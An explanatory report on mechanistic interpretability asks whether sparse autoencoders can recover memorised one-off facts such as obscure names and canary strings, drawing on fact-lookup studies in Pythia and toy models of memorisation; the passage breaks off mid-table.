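# Can sparse autoencoders recover rare names, memorised strings and other one-off facts?

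## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what is being asked of it?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each snapshot of that activity from a few parts, picked from a list that can run to millions. Researchers hope each part will stand for one thing a person can recognise, such as French text or a particular basketball player. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by working out what happens inside them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) described sparse autoencoders and their close relatives as the field's most popular way of taking a network apart without deciding beforehand what to look for.

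Language models also memorise many things that they could not work out from anything else they have learned, such as the birthplace of a minor politician or the digits of a serial number. No experiment has yet directly settled whether a sparse autoencoder can pick out such material.

### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and a final step converts the result into a probability for every token that could come next. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives an introductory example in which a vector beginning with 1.17 ends up as probabilities for words like "sleeps" and "jumps".

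Between layers, the model carries one vector per token, called the residual stream. According to *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), this vector encodes everything the model has computed about the token so far. In GPT-3 it has 12,288 entries. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it in two stages. First, attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "Jordan" can include the information that "Michael" came just before. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The intermediate numbers are called neurons, and the values of the neurons or the residual stream on a given text are called activations.

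Individual neurons are poor units to study because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore study directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the entries of a vector. On this view, each feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, has its own direction. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. When several features are present, their directions add up.

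A vector with 12,288 entries has room for only 12,288 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, with some overlap between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then restore them. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was usually absent, it stored more than two, at overlapping angles. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but features that rarely occur rarely interfere with one another. It is less certain how far this applies to large models, and Sharkey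 and colleagues leave open whether superposition is what actually happens in them or merely a useful way to think about them.

Researchers test ideas about directions in a few standard ways. Probing trains a simple classifier to read a property off the activations, such as whether a sentence concerns basketball. It takes little compute, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that it is supervised, so somebody has to name the concept and supply labelled examples. A probe that works also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Ablation tests whether the model uses it by removing part of an activation, or overwriting it with a value from another text, and observing how the output changes. Steering adds to an activation along a chosen direction to push the model's behaviour one way. Steering results need careful interpretation because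 the same intervention can work on one input and fail or misfire on another, as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out.

### How the autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts to start from. Its input is an activation x with d entries. An encoder turns x into a much longer list z with n entries, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder turns z back into x′, an approximation of x. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version, which here needs only a small change of notation:

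```
z    = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)
x′   = W_dec z + b
loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ ‖z‖₁
```

W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b and b_enc are fixed offsets, and training sets all four. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that adds up the entries of z and multiplies the total by λ, a number the researcher picks, so the autoencoder learns to keep that total low. A common variant, TopK, drops this penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z, setting the rest to zero.

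Each entry of z is a latent. The matching column of W_dec is the latent's direction, and all the latents together make up the dictionary. Many papers call latents "features", but the question in this report depends on the difference between the two. A feature is something the language model represents, and the model may well represent a feature for which the dictionary has no latent.

In an example with invented numbers, the activation has three entries, x = (3, 1.28, 1.54), and the dictionary has four latents. For simplicity, the offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. We then get each latent's score by multiplying its direction by x, entry by entry, and adding the results.

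| Latent stands for | Direction | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| text about basketball | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 |
| a person's full name | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 |
| one particular player | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.1 |
| legal text | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.568 |

TopK with k = 2 keeps the basketball latent and the full-name latent. The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1.2, 1.6). The squared error is 0.01, and the squared length of x is 13.01, so the reconstruction is close to perfect by the measure that guides training, even though it has lost the one part that identified the player. The version with a penalty can also lose that part. Once λ reaches 0.2, the loss on this activation is lowest with the player latent at zero. At λ = 0.2, the two strong latents shrink slightly, to 2.9 and 1.9. Real models may store names much more strongly than this. The example shows only that the loss weights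 a component by its size, and a small component can matter a lot to what the model writes next.

Sparsity is needed because there are more latents than entries in x, so infinitely many combinations of latents could give the same activation. Requiring that only a few latents be active narrows the choice. Bricken and colleagues compare this to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long signal from a short measurement when most of the signal is zero. The loss doesn't measure whether latents are meaningful, so it is an empirical finding that they are so often readable. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that sparsity remains a good proxy for interpretability when training optimises strongly for it.

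Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary with only one latent active at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by placing latents everywhere, but would reveal no structure. A wide enough dictionary can therefore have a latent for anything. For most purposes, a dictionary with one latent per example would be a useless list. But a random identifier has nothing in common with any other example, so it is less clear what would be better than giving it its own latent.

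Actual dictionaries are far from that limit and leave a reconstruction error, the part of the activation they fail to rebuild. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the real activation. The autoencoder scored 98.2% against the usual baseline, which sets the activation to zero, but zeroing does so much damage that almost any reconstruction would score well. By the comparison they prefer, GPT-4 with the reconstruction predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Both numbers are averages over ordinary text, where memorised identifiers rarely appear, so an autoencoder could lose all of them and score about the same.

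### Where the question comes from

In December 2023 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a post on how a language model looks up which sport an athlete plays. Lawrence Chan, an AI alignment researcher, commented that a wide enough sparse autoencoder would probably find the feature for a common name like "Michael Jordan", since many examples share it. He was much less sure about "one-off cases without internal structure like predicting canary strings". He was guessing in both cases, as he reported no experiment and the DeepMind team had not tried sparse autoencoders either. Chan was inclined to train a few on the problem, if it took little effort, and confirm that the obvious uses would not help.

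A canary string is a unique random identifier that people put into documents so that they can filter those documents out of training data, or detect that a model trained on them. *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good practice for AI benchmarks, recommends putting one in every public file of a test for both purposes. The practice became popular with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from 2022, whose makers asked developers to discard any text containing a specific hexadecimal string. The post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that developers did not always do so, and that some frontier models can reproduce the string. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) used the word earlier for artificial phrases that the experimenters inserted into the training data, a different number of times for different models, to measure how much a network memorises by accident.

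A random hexadecimal string is a good example because a model that has not stored it has only a one in sixteen chance of guessing the next digit, however much it has learned about the world.

### Three cases

The examples in Chan's comment, Michael Jordan and a canary string, are far apart, and most memorised facts fall somewhere between them. Three test cases cover the range.

- **A famous name**, such as Michael Jordan. It occurs in a huge number of documents, in the company of basketball, Chicago and much else. Elhage and colleagues had already mentioned a token referring to a specific famous person as the kind of thing a feature in a language model might be.
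- **An obscure name**, say a county judge who turns up in a handful of documents. General knowledge still goes some way here. The surname may hint at where the family came from, and the surrounding text will show that this is a judge. The judge's date of birth, on the other hand, the model has to store by itself.
- **A random memorised string**, for which a canary string will stand. General knowledge may show that some identifier belongs at this point in the file, and perhaps how long it should be. It gives no help with the characters.

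Items along this range differ in how often they occur and in how much they have in common with other items, and these two properties can vary separately. The BIG-bench string is arbitrary but not especially rare, because its makers meant it to appear in every task and every discussion of the benchmark, and later benchmarks included it in their own strings. Rarity might therefore not explain an autoencoder's failure on that string, but it would be the first explanation to consider if the autoencoder failed on the county judge.

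The cases also differ in form. A model can represent a whole person at the last token of their name, but it has to predict a memorised string one token at a time. A latent that stayed equally active throughout a canary string could mark the string as familiar, but it could not by itself pick out the next character, because its contribution would be the same at every step.

### What it would mean to recover a fact

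Researchers could mean at least three things by saying that an autoencoder recovers a memorised fact, and the tests for them are different.

The strictest claim about the dictionary is that it contains a dedicated latent, one that fires for this item and for little else. Checking this means testing that the latent fires whenever the item appears and that it does not fire otherwise. The second test is easy to skip. Gao and colleagues cite an example from Bills and colleagues (2023), in which a neuron fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an automated grader gave a high score to the much broader explanation "stop". Similarly, a latent whose strongest examples all mention Michael Jordan might respond to basketball stars in general.

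A weaker claim is that the information survives in a combination of latents. No single latent represents the judge, but several together might identify the judge. A probe on the latents can test this. Another test is to replace the activation with its reconstruction, as Gao and colleagues did with GPT-4, and see whether the model still gives the right date or continues the string. Substitution is the better test for names. A human reader who sees that a "Michael" latent and a "Jordan" latent are both active can work out who the text is about, but both would be active even in a model that had never connected the two words with a basketball player.

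Someone might also want a sparse autoencoder to explain the lookup itself, the computation by which the model gets from the tokens of a name to the fact. Its dictionary does not show how the weights do this. Sharkey and colleagues note that the method finds directions in the activations, which are the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms, while the mechanisms are in the weights and need further analysis. A latent for Michael Jordan just after the layers that recognise him would show that recognition had happened there, but not how those layers did it.

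The answers to these questions can therefore differ for the same item. Michael Jordan might have a dedicated latent while the lookup remains unexplained. The county judge might have no such latent, but the combination of latents could still preserve enough information for the model to give the right date of birth. A latent might fire reliably on every copy of a canary string, yet the model might still get the next character wrong when it runs on the reconstruction.

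## What does it mean for a fact to lack internal structure?

Chan's doubt about canary strings rested on the idea that they have no internal structure. He drew on *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind, which he had commented on. The team spent six or seven person-months trying to explain how a language model recalls one simple kind of fact, and largely failed. They came to suspect that there was little to find, because if memorised facts have nothing in common that a network could use, the network's workings may have no description much shorter than the list of facts.

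### How a model looks up an athlete's sport

The Google DeepMind team studied Pythia 2.8B, an openly available language model with 32 layers, numbered from zero. Each prompt contained one completed example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, and then an unfinished sentence such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The answer was always baseball, basketball or American football. From several thousand athletes, the team kept 1,500 for whom the model put more than half of its probability on the right sport. They set this threshold to exclude most lucky guesses, since a model guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time. The team acknowledges that the filtering probably still introduced some bias.

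By disabling parts of the model and measuring the damage, the team divided the process into three stages:

1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the parts of the name together at its last token. For a two-token name, the result is close to a plain sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname.
2. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6, with about 50,000 neurons in all, turn this sum into a vector in which each sport has its own direction.
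3. Attention in later layers copies the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

The team could greatly simplify the first and last stages. When they replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a fixed linear readout, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They then gave the model the name alone and removed attention from layer 2 onwards. The readout still gave the right sport 85% of the time after layer 6, and up to 94% when they also included the MLPs of later layers. So Pythia retrieves Jordan's sport when it processes his name, even when the text doesn't mention sport.

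Nanda and colleagues call the second stage's output a multi-token embedding. An ordinary embedding is the vector a model looks up for a single token. "Michael Jordan" takes two tokens, and neither identifies him on its own because many other people share each name. The five MLPs produce the vector that the whole name would have if it were one token. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), Geva and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that early layers build such representations for names like "Beats Music". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) adds that a word's representation appears in the MLPs' output before it appears in the vector at the word's last token.

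*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) separates the roles of attention and the MLP more sharply. Busigin and Pinter split ordinary words into two pieces, such as "po" and "or" for "poor", and moved activations from splits that the model handled well into splits that it handled badly. In Llama 2 7B, when the two words differed in their first piece, the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap between the bad split and the good one. When they differed in their second piece, attention closed only 1% and the MLP of the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore carries the earlier piece forward and the MLP combines it with the later one. This pattern held across twelve models. The method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it does not cover full names or random strings.

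None of this explains how the MLPs map a name to a sport, the question Nanda and colleagues most wanted to answer.

### Two hypotheses about the five layers

Adding up evidence from each part of a name is not enough to recall a fact about the person. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but it doesn't follow that someone called Michael Duncan did. Some part of the network has to respond to the combination of first and last name.

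The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect combinations of name tokens and directly output everything the model has stored about the person. Each athlete would use many neurons, which would also be shared with many other athletes. Google DeepMind found three results against this. First, cutting the connections between the five MLPs hurt performance, so later layers must use what earlier ones have computed. Second, when the team disabled neurons one at a time and tested nine facts about Michael Jordan, different facts depended mostly on different neurons. Third, the neurons that fed the sport readout got much of their response to the full name from earlier neurons, and the median neuron produced only about 23% of that response itself.

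The second hypothesis was "hash and lookup". A hash function scrambles its input into random-looking output, and the same input always gives the same output. In this hypothesis, the first few MLPs scramble each name into a vector almost at right angles to every other name's vector, even when the names share a token. Later MLPs map the scrambled vectors to sports. Scrambling would help by removing the misleading resemblance between Michael Jordan and Michael Smith.

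If the strong form of this were true, each name would have a direction unrelated to all the others halfway through the lookup, and a sparse autoencoder trained there could hardly do better than one latent per name. Chan called hash and lookup the "pathological worst case", with no interpretable features to recover beyond trivial ones.

The strong form predicts that the sport would be unreadable from the activations during the scrambling and would then appear suddenly. The team trained linear probes on 80% of the names and tested them on the rest. On the summed name tokens, before any of the five MLPs had run, the probes scored about 50%, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly, with a marked jump between layers 4 and 5. These results rule out pure scrambling. Pythia's early MLPs also gave larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, whereas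 a pure hash would treat them alike.

A weaker version remains possible, in which the early layers partly scramble the name while already adding some information about the sport. The team found this version extremely hard to refute. For a linear layer, the average output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal the average for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most of the MLPs went 60% to 70% of the way towards breaking this equality, compared with 20% to 40% when the team shuffled their weights. Some of the lookup is also visible in a single layer 5 neuron, which responded more strongly to a baseball player than to another athlete in about 89% of random pairs. However, it also fired on unrelated text such as the "External" in "External Links".

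Because a language model might be too messy for this kind of work, the team also trained networks of one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to random yes-or-no labels. They had all the data and knew that no rule connected the inputs to the labels, but they still found no sparsity inside the networks and no meaningful intermediate states. They left these experiments out of the post on memorisation and told Chan, when he asked, that they had done so because the results were uniformly negative. Without a published set-up, it is hard to give the results much weight. They suggest that Pythia's messiness was not the only obstacle, but they do not suggest that a different search would also have failed.

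### The lookup-table argument

In the fourth post, Google DeepMind argues that failure was to be expected. The argument concerns pure memorisation, a task where earlier examples don't help with a new one beyond providing base rates. For example, learning that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help in working out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

It also needs two kinds of feature. A microfeature is specific to one example or to a tight cluster of closely related ones. A macrofeature is common to many examples, and could help with new ones if it is relevant to the task. The terms come by analogy from physics, where a microstate gives the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas and a macrostate gives its temperature and pressure. The argument has four steps:

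1. Pure memorisation has no relevant macrofeatures. If there were one, it would help with new examples, and the task would no longer be pure memorisation.
2. The intermediate states of the network can therefore represent only irrelevant macrofeatures or combinations of microfeatures. "First name is George" is an irrelevant macrofeature. It survives all the way through Pythia's lookup but does not settle anyone's sport.
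3. On any finite list of inputs, each neuron is exactly a weighted sum of microfeatures. The weight for an input is simply the neuron's output on it.
4. In a network that generalises, some of these sums also have a shorter description. A neuron in an image classifier might be high on just those pictures with a vertical edge on the left. In pure memorisation no such description is available, because it would have to be a relevant macrofeature.

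The only reading left is the lookup table itself, a list of inputs with the output for each.

In a small example with invented numbers, two neurons sort four athletes, and the network predicts "basketball" if the neurons' outputs add up to more than 3.

| Athlete | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Jordan | 3 | 1 | 4 | basketball |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 4 | 4 | basketball |
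| George Brett | 2 | 0 | 2 | baseball |
| Aaron Judge | 1 | 1 | 2 | baseball |

We can write neuron 1 as 3 × "is Michael Jordan" + 2 × "is George Brett" + 1 × "is Aaron Judge". This is exact, but it only copies out a column of the table. The order Jordan, Brett, Judge, Duncan doesn't correspond to any useful property of the four men, and needn't, because only the totals affect the answer. Moving 2 from Duncan's entry under neuron 2 to his entry under neuron 1 would change both neurons but not the network's behaviour.

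Neuron 2 is a little more meaningful. It averages 2.5 on the basketball players and 0.5 on the baseball players, so it gives a rough version of the answer. Nanda and colleagues allow for this, since the state partway through a lookup is a partial sum of the final output and should resemble it. That would fit both the smooth rise in probe accuracy and the baseball neuron. The argument rules out a meaningful intermediate step between the name and the answer, but not a partly computed answer.

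### Testing the premises

The third step is true but doesn't carry much weight, because it holds equally for networks that generalise, as Google DeepMind points out. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a richer version of it. They prove that an MLP with one layer of neurons can be written as

```
MLP(z) = (1/F) Σ y_i K(x_i, z)
```

where x_1 to x_F are stored inputs, y_i is the layer's output on x_i, and K measures how closely a new input z matches each of them from the point of view of the layer's neurons. When z is one of the stored inputs, the match with the right item provides the signal and the partial matches with other items add cross-talk. This says something about how a lookup is organised, which the bare table doesn't. However, it holds whatever the layer has learned, as long as the stored inputs are varied enough, and it gives no meaning to any neuron.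 It also needs at least as many stored inputs as neurons, so the 1,500 athletes would be too few for one of Pythia's layers, which have about 10,000 neurons each.

Garcia and colleagues built a network by hand that is more informative about the fourth step. They filled the matrices that feed its neurons with random numbers and put all the facts into the matrix that reads the neurons out, so the neurons have no meaning by construction. When the inputs and outputs are spread evenly in all directions, the number of facts the network can store still grows with its size at the best rate that information theory allows. A network can evidently memorise efficiently without any interpretable neurons, though a trained network need not work this way.

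The first step follows from the definition, so its importance depends on how many real tasks fit that definition. The sports task doesn't quite fit. A probe that scores 50% on the bare name tokens is using something that carries over from one athlete to another, perhaps the cultural origin of a name or a rare surname that belongs to one famous player. Google DeepMind calls such cases "memorisation with rules of thumb". English plurals are another example, since adding "s" to a noun usually works but a model has to memorise "children". Facts can also help predict one another, as when a player's team almost determines which city he plays in. Wherever a rule helps, there is a relevant macrofeature to look for, and the lookup-table argument applies only to what the rules don't predict.

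Shortcuts may account for more correct answers than expected. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined 1,209 facts from a widely used test set, all of which the older model GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They judged that 510 were likely to rest on shortcuts, such as assuming that a person with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden, and that 365 were about subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. They then built separate sets of examples for real recall, shortcuts and guesswork, using invented people for the shortcuts. The middle MLP layers at the end of the name mattered most in real recall, but no single place was decisive for shortcuts. A mixed set still showed the pattern of real recall when only a third of its examples were real recall, so an average over many facts can hide the difference.

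For the county judge, then, a correct date of birth is better evidence of memorisation than a correct birthplace. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, similarly distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones such as arithmetic. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use birthdays as their main example of arbitrary facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. On their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur exactly once, a model should make up at least 20% of birthdays after its initial training. Kalai and Vempala find no such statistical reason for errors on facts that tend to occur more than once, so repetition can make a fact learnable without making it less arbitrary.

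There is a gap between the second step and the fourth, because a network that does not need shared features may form them anyway. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, 2025) had networks memorise which points in a graph are joined. On the usual account, each point u gets an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a weight matrix W records the links, so that Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v) is large only when u and v are joined. In their experiments, training instead arranged the vectors to reflect distances across the whole graph, including between points that had never appeared together.

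This arrangement helped the network find paths. One graph had many equally long arms leading out from a central point, and the task was to give the full path from the centre to the end of an arm. The network could do this even for arms where it had memorised only the separate links and had never seen the full path. With a plain lookup table, it would have had to learn to chain many lookups together with no guidance on the steps in between. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also found the arrangement in networks that had learned only the links, and in cases where it was no more compact than a table. They do not have a full explanation for it.

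Each link in these graphs is arbitrary, but together the links form a structure that the vectors reflect. Facts about people can also form a structure, since athletes share teams and opponents, but random labels on pairs of integers and the characters of a canary string do not. The finding therefore weakens the lookup-table argument more for names than for random strings, although the experiments used artificial graphs rather than facts from ordinary text.

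### Is "Michael Jordan" a microfeature or a macrofeature?

The fourth post gives "is Michael Jordan" as its first example of a microfeature. Chan says he is using the same terminology but calls it a macrofeature. Both labels are right, because the choice between them depends on what counts as one example.

In the sports task, each athlete is one example, so "is Michael Jordan" is true of one input in 1,500 and gives no information about the rest. But Pythia was trained to predict text, where each passage that mentions Jordan is a separate example. Thousands of passages share the feature, and training on some of them helps the model predict words such as "Chicago" or "Bulls" in others. Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on activations from ordinary text too, so whether a dictionary has a latent for Jordan depends on the number of passages that mention him rather than the number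 of athletes.

The same test gives different results for a canary string copied into a thousand documents, depending on what counts as an example. If each distinct identifier is one example, the string is a microfeature, and no other identifier helps to predict it. If each document is one example, "this is that string" is true of a thousand examples, and a model that has seen some copies can complete the next one from its first few characters. The string then looks like a macrofeature, although Chan thought canary strings had no macrofeatures.

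The definition is somewhat ambiguous. A microfeature can also belong to a tight cluster of closely related examples, and a thousand copies of the same string might be such a cluster, since Google DeepMind doesn't specify how different two examples must be to count separately. Passages about Jordan differ, and recognising him helps predict different words in each, whereas every copy of the string has the same continuation.

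| Item | If each item is one example | If each document is one example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Jordan | microfeature | macrofeature, useful for many different predictions |
| An obscure county judge | microfeature | close to a microfeature, with only a handful of documents |
| A canary string in one document | microfeature | microfeature |
| A canary string in a thousand documents | microfeature | unclear: common, but useful for only one continuation |

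A sparse autoencoder might therefore learn to recognise a widely copied canary string as a whole, even though its characters are arbitrary. It has no such repetition to learn from when a string occurs only once.

### What the authors expected from a sparse autoencoder

Nanda and colleagues did most of their work before sparse autoencoders became popular, and wrote that they would probably try them if they were starting again. They expected the obvious latents to be ones like "first name is Michael", "last name is Jordan" and "plays basketball". They also thought it fairly likely that the model has a feature for each person, such as "is Michael Jordan". An autoencoder might learn these features if it were "extremely wide", because there are so many people and things to cover. Apart from rules of thumb about names, they did not expect many meaningful latents for groups of athletes.

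This guess is compatible with the lookup-table argument, which rules out shared features that would explain the route from name to sport, not features for single people. But they did not think latents for single people would explain the lookup. A latent's direction usually runs across many neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function to a mixture of many directions, so following a name through a layer would in principle require understanding every neuron in it. If an autoencoder found a perfect latent for each of the four athletes in the example above, we could say that Jordan's latent drives neuron 1 to 3 and neuron 2 to 1, but that only repeats the first row of the table. Partly for this reason, they suggested that researchers treat the lookup as a black box and study its output.

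They measured a direction for each sport, so they also did not establish that Pythia has a direction for each person. One experiment came closer. For each athlete, the team took the vector from partway through the lookup and removed everything they could build from the vectors of the other 1,500 or so athletes. On what remained, the baseball neuron still distinguished baseball players from other athletes, scoring about 60% where chance is 50%. This result does not show whether the neuron was using information specific to each person, as it first appeared. Google DeepMind later realised that if each vector is noisy, the subtraction can leave behind some of the "plays baseball" direction that all the baseball players share, and the neuron could have been using that instead.

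## Does a network store a memorised item as a direction that could be found?

Google DeepMind's experiments left open whether Pythia has a direction for each athlete. If a model has no such direction, a sparse autoencoder cannot find one. Work on small artificial networks supports two accounts of storage. In one, a network gives each memorised example its own direction. In the other, a fact is spread across every entry in a weight matrix and affects the activations only when the network retrieves it.

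### One direction per training example

Passages that a language model can recite word for word look ideal for superposition, because only one is present at a time, so their directions can overlap without interfering. The model could in principle use a separate neuron to detect each passage and trigger its continuation, but Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that this would waste a great many neurons.

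The team tested this on the kind of toy network that Elhage and colleagues had used. Each input is a list of 10,000 features. Each feature is zero 99.9% of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so about ten are active in any example. After scaling every input x to length 1, the team trained the network to squeeze it into two numbers, h, and then rebuild it:

```
h  = W x
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)
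```

Elhage and colleagues trained their networks on an endless supply of new examples, whereas Henighan and colleagues used a fixed set of T examples and varied T.

With few training examples, the directions that W gives to the 10,000 features look randomly scattered, but the h vectors for the examples form a regular polygon with one example at each corner. The team calls the directions of these corners "data point features". With more than about 10,000 examples, the network represents five of the general features as a pentagon and largely ignores the rest. Between these two ranges, the team could not tell what the network was doing. Around the transition, the network's error on new examples rose before it fell, a pattern known as double descent.

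To see how the polygon works, suppose there are four examples, no two of which share an active feature. Suppose also that b is zero and that W sends the examples to (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Given the first example, the network in effect takes the dot product of (1, 0) with each corner, which gives scores of 1, 0, −1 and 0. It then multiplies each stored example by its score and adds the results. ReLU removes the negative copy of the third example, leaving an exact copy of the first. With five or more corners, neighbours also get positive scores, so the network needs longer vectors and a negative b to cancel them. Given unlimited numerical precision, it could memorise any number of such examples in two dimensions.

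To measure how much room an example gets, the team defined its dimensionality:

```
D_i = ‖h_i‖² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²
```

Here ĥ_i is h_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all the examples, including i itself. For the first corner of the square, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the example has half a dimension. In a regular polygon with T corners, each example gets 2/T, an equal share of the two dimensions. The same formula works for features. On small datasets the examples have the high values, and on large datasets the five features that form a pentagon do.

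Henighan and colleagues chose the set-up to make the effect as strong as possible. Very rare features keep the examples from overlapping, and the rescaling makes them equally long, which suits this kind of memorisation.

### When do general features take over?

Two outside researchers repeated the experiment. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but his networks switched to general features at about 20,000 examples, compared with about 5,000 in the original. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, made them less sparse, and saw very similar arrangements. He also found double descent with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the layers.

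Jermyn found that the timing of the switch depends on how often the features occur. Networks trained on features of very different rarity all switched once the dataset was large enough to contain each feature about ten times, though the pattern was less clean in networks with more than two hidden dimensions. Jermyn also tested whether networks switch because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, stops the vectors from growing and leaves no room for separate examples, but changing the strength of the penalty did not move the switch.

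The figure of ten may reflect what training finds rather than what fits the data best. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Jermyn and two of the original authors attributed the messy middle to failed optimisation, which they expect to be much less common in realistic models with more dimensions. After trying a range of learning rates, they found that memorising solutions had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. If features are as rare as in the original set-up, each one appears about 500 times in that many examples.

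Above about 1,000 training examples, some examples share features and exact memorisation becomes impossible, so the network gradually moves to memorising clusters of similar examples. Where a cluster shares one direction, even a perfect autoencoder could not recover its members separately. Anthropic asked readers to treat these results like a colleague's preliminary experiments.

### Repeated examples

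The web contains a lot of exactly repeated text, including software licences, Bible verses, spam and the BIG-bench canary string. Jermyn came closer to this situation in another experiment, where he repeated a single example within a large dataset. Two or three copies made no qualitative difference, but with five copies among 30,000 examples, the repeated example kept its own direction alongside four general features, replacing a fifth that the network would normally have learned.

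A rough calculation suggests why five copies were enough, if his features were as rare as those in the original study. Each feature would then occur in about 30 of the 30,000 examples and make up about a tenth of the squared length of each example it occurs in. If each example has a squared length of 1, reconstructing a feature perfectly removes about 3 units of squared error in total, while reconstructing the repeated example perfectly removes 5, one for each copy.

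So a network can hold a special case among general features without switching entirely from memorising to generalising. This makes it more likely that an autoencoder could recover strings that recur in web data, because such a string could have its own direction and would appear often in the autoencoder's training data.

The number five doesn't carry over to real language models, though, because five in 30,000 is one example in 6,000, and hardly any web string makes up that much of the data. The share does seem to matter there. *Hubble* (2025) describes models of 1 and 8 billion parameters trained on ordinary English text with book passages, biographies and test sets deliberately inserted. These models memorised a password better when it appeared once in a smaller corpus than when it appeared once in a larger one. They could also forget inserted text that stopped appearing during training.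 But a large model has thousands of dimensions instead of two, so a string might get its own direction with a much smaller share of the data.

A network can also store memorised items alongside general knowledge without each item having its own direction. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a task in which most training labels follow a simple rule and the rest are random, with nothing to mark which are which. A plain linear classifier could not do well on both kinds at once, but some much larger models could. Part of such a model's response follows the rule. Another part is strong only when the input closely matches a stored example, so it can correct the label for that example with little effect on the output for new inputs. In one version, the neurons' input weights are random and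 fixed, and training stores both the rule and the memorised labels in the output weights.

### Facts as associations in the weights

An associative memory works in a similar way. It stores pairs of vectors, a key k that prompts the memory and a value v that it should return. To store a pair, one multiplies every entry of the value by every entry of the key, which gives a grid of numbers called an outer product. Adding up the grids for all the pairs gives a single weight matrix:

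```
W   = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …
W k = v₁(k₁·k) + v₂(k₂·k) + …
```

The second line shows that querying with k retrieves every stored value, each weighted by how well its key matches k, much as in Garcia and colleagues' formula for an MLP.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the key for Michael Jordan is (1, 0) and its value, "basketball", is (0, 1). The key for the county judge is (0, 1) and its value, the birth month "March", is (0.8, −0.6). Then

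```
W = [ 0   0.8 ]
    [ 1  −0.6 ]
```

Jordan's key returns exactly (0, 1). The judge's fact adds nothing to this output because the two keys are at right angles. A network that had never learned the judge's birthday would produce the same activations on text about Jordan, so nobody could use those activations to distinguish the two networks. The stored month appears in the activations only when the judge's key is present.

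Now add a third pair. The opening characters of a canary string have the key (−0.6, −0.8), and the next character, "7", has the value (−0.8, −0.6). The matrix becomes

```
W = [ 0.48   1.44 ]
    [ 1.36  −0.12 ]
```

The network answers with whichever value best matches the output:

| Key | Output | "basketball" | "March" | "7" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
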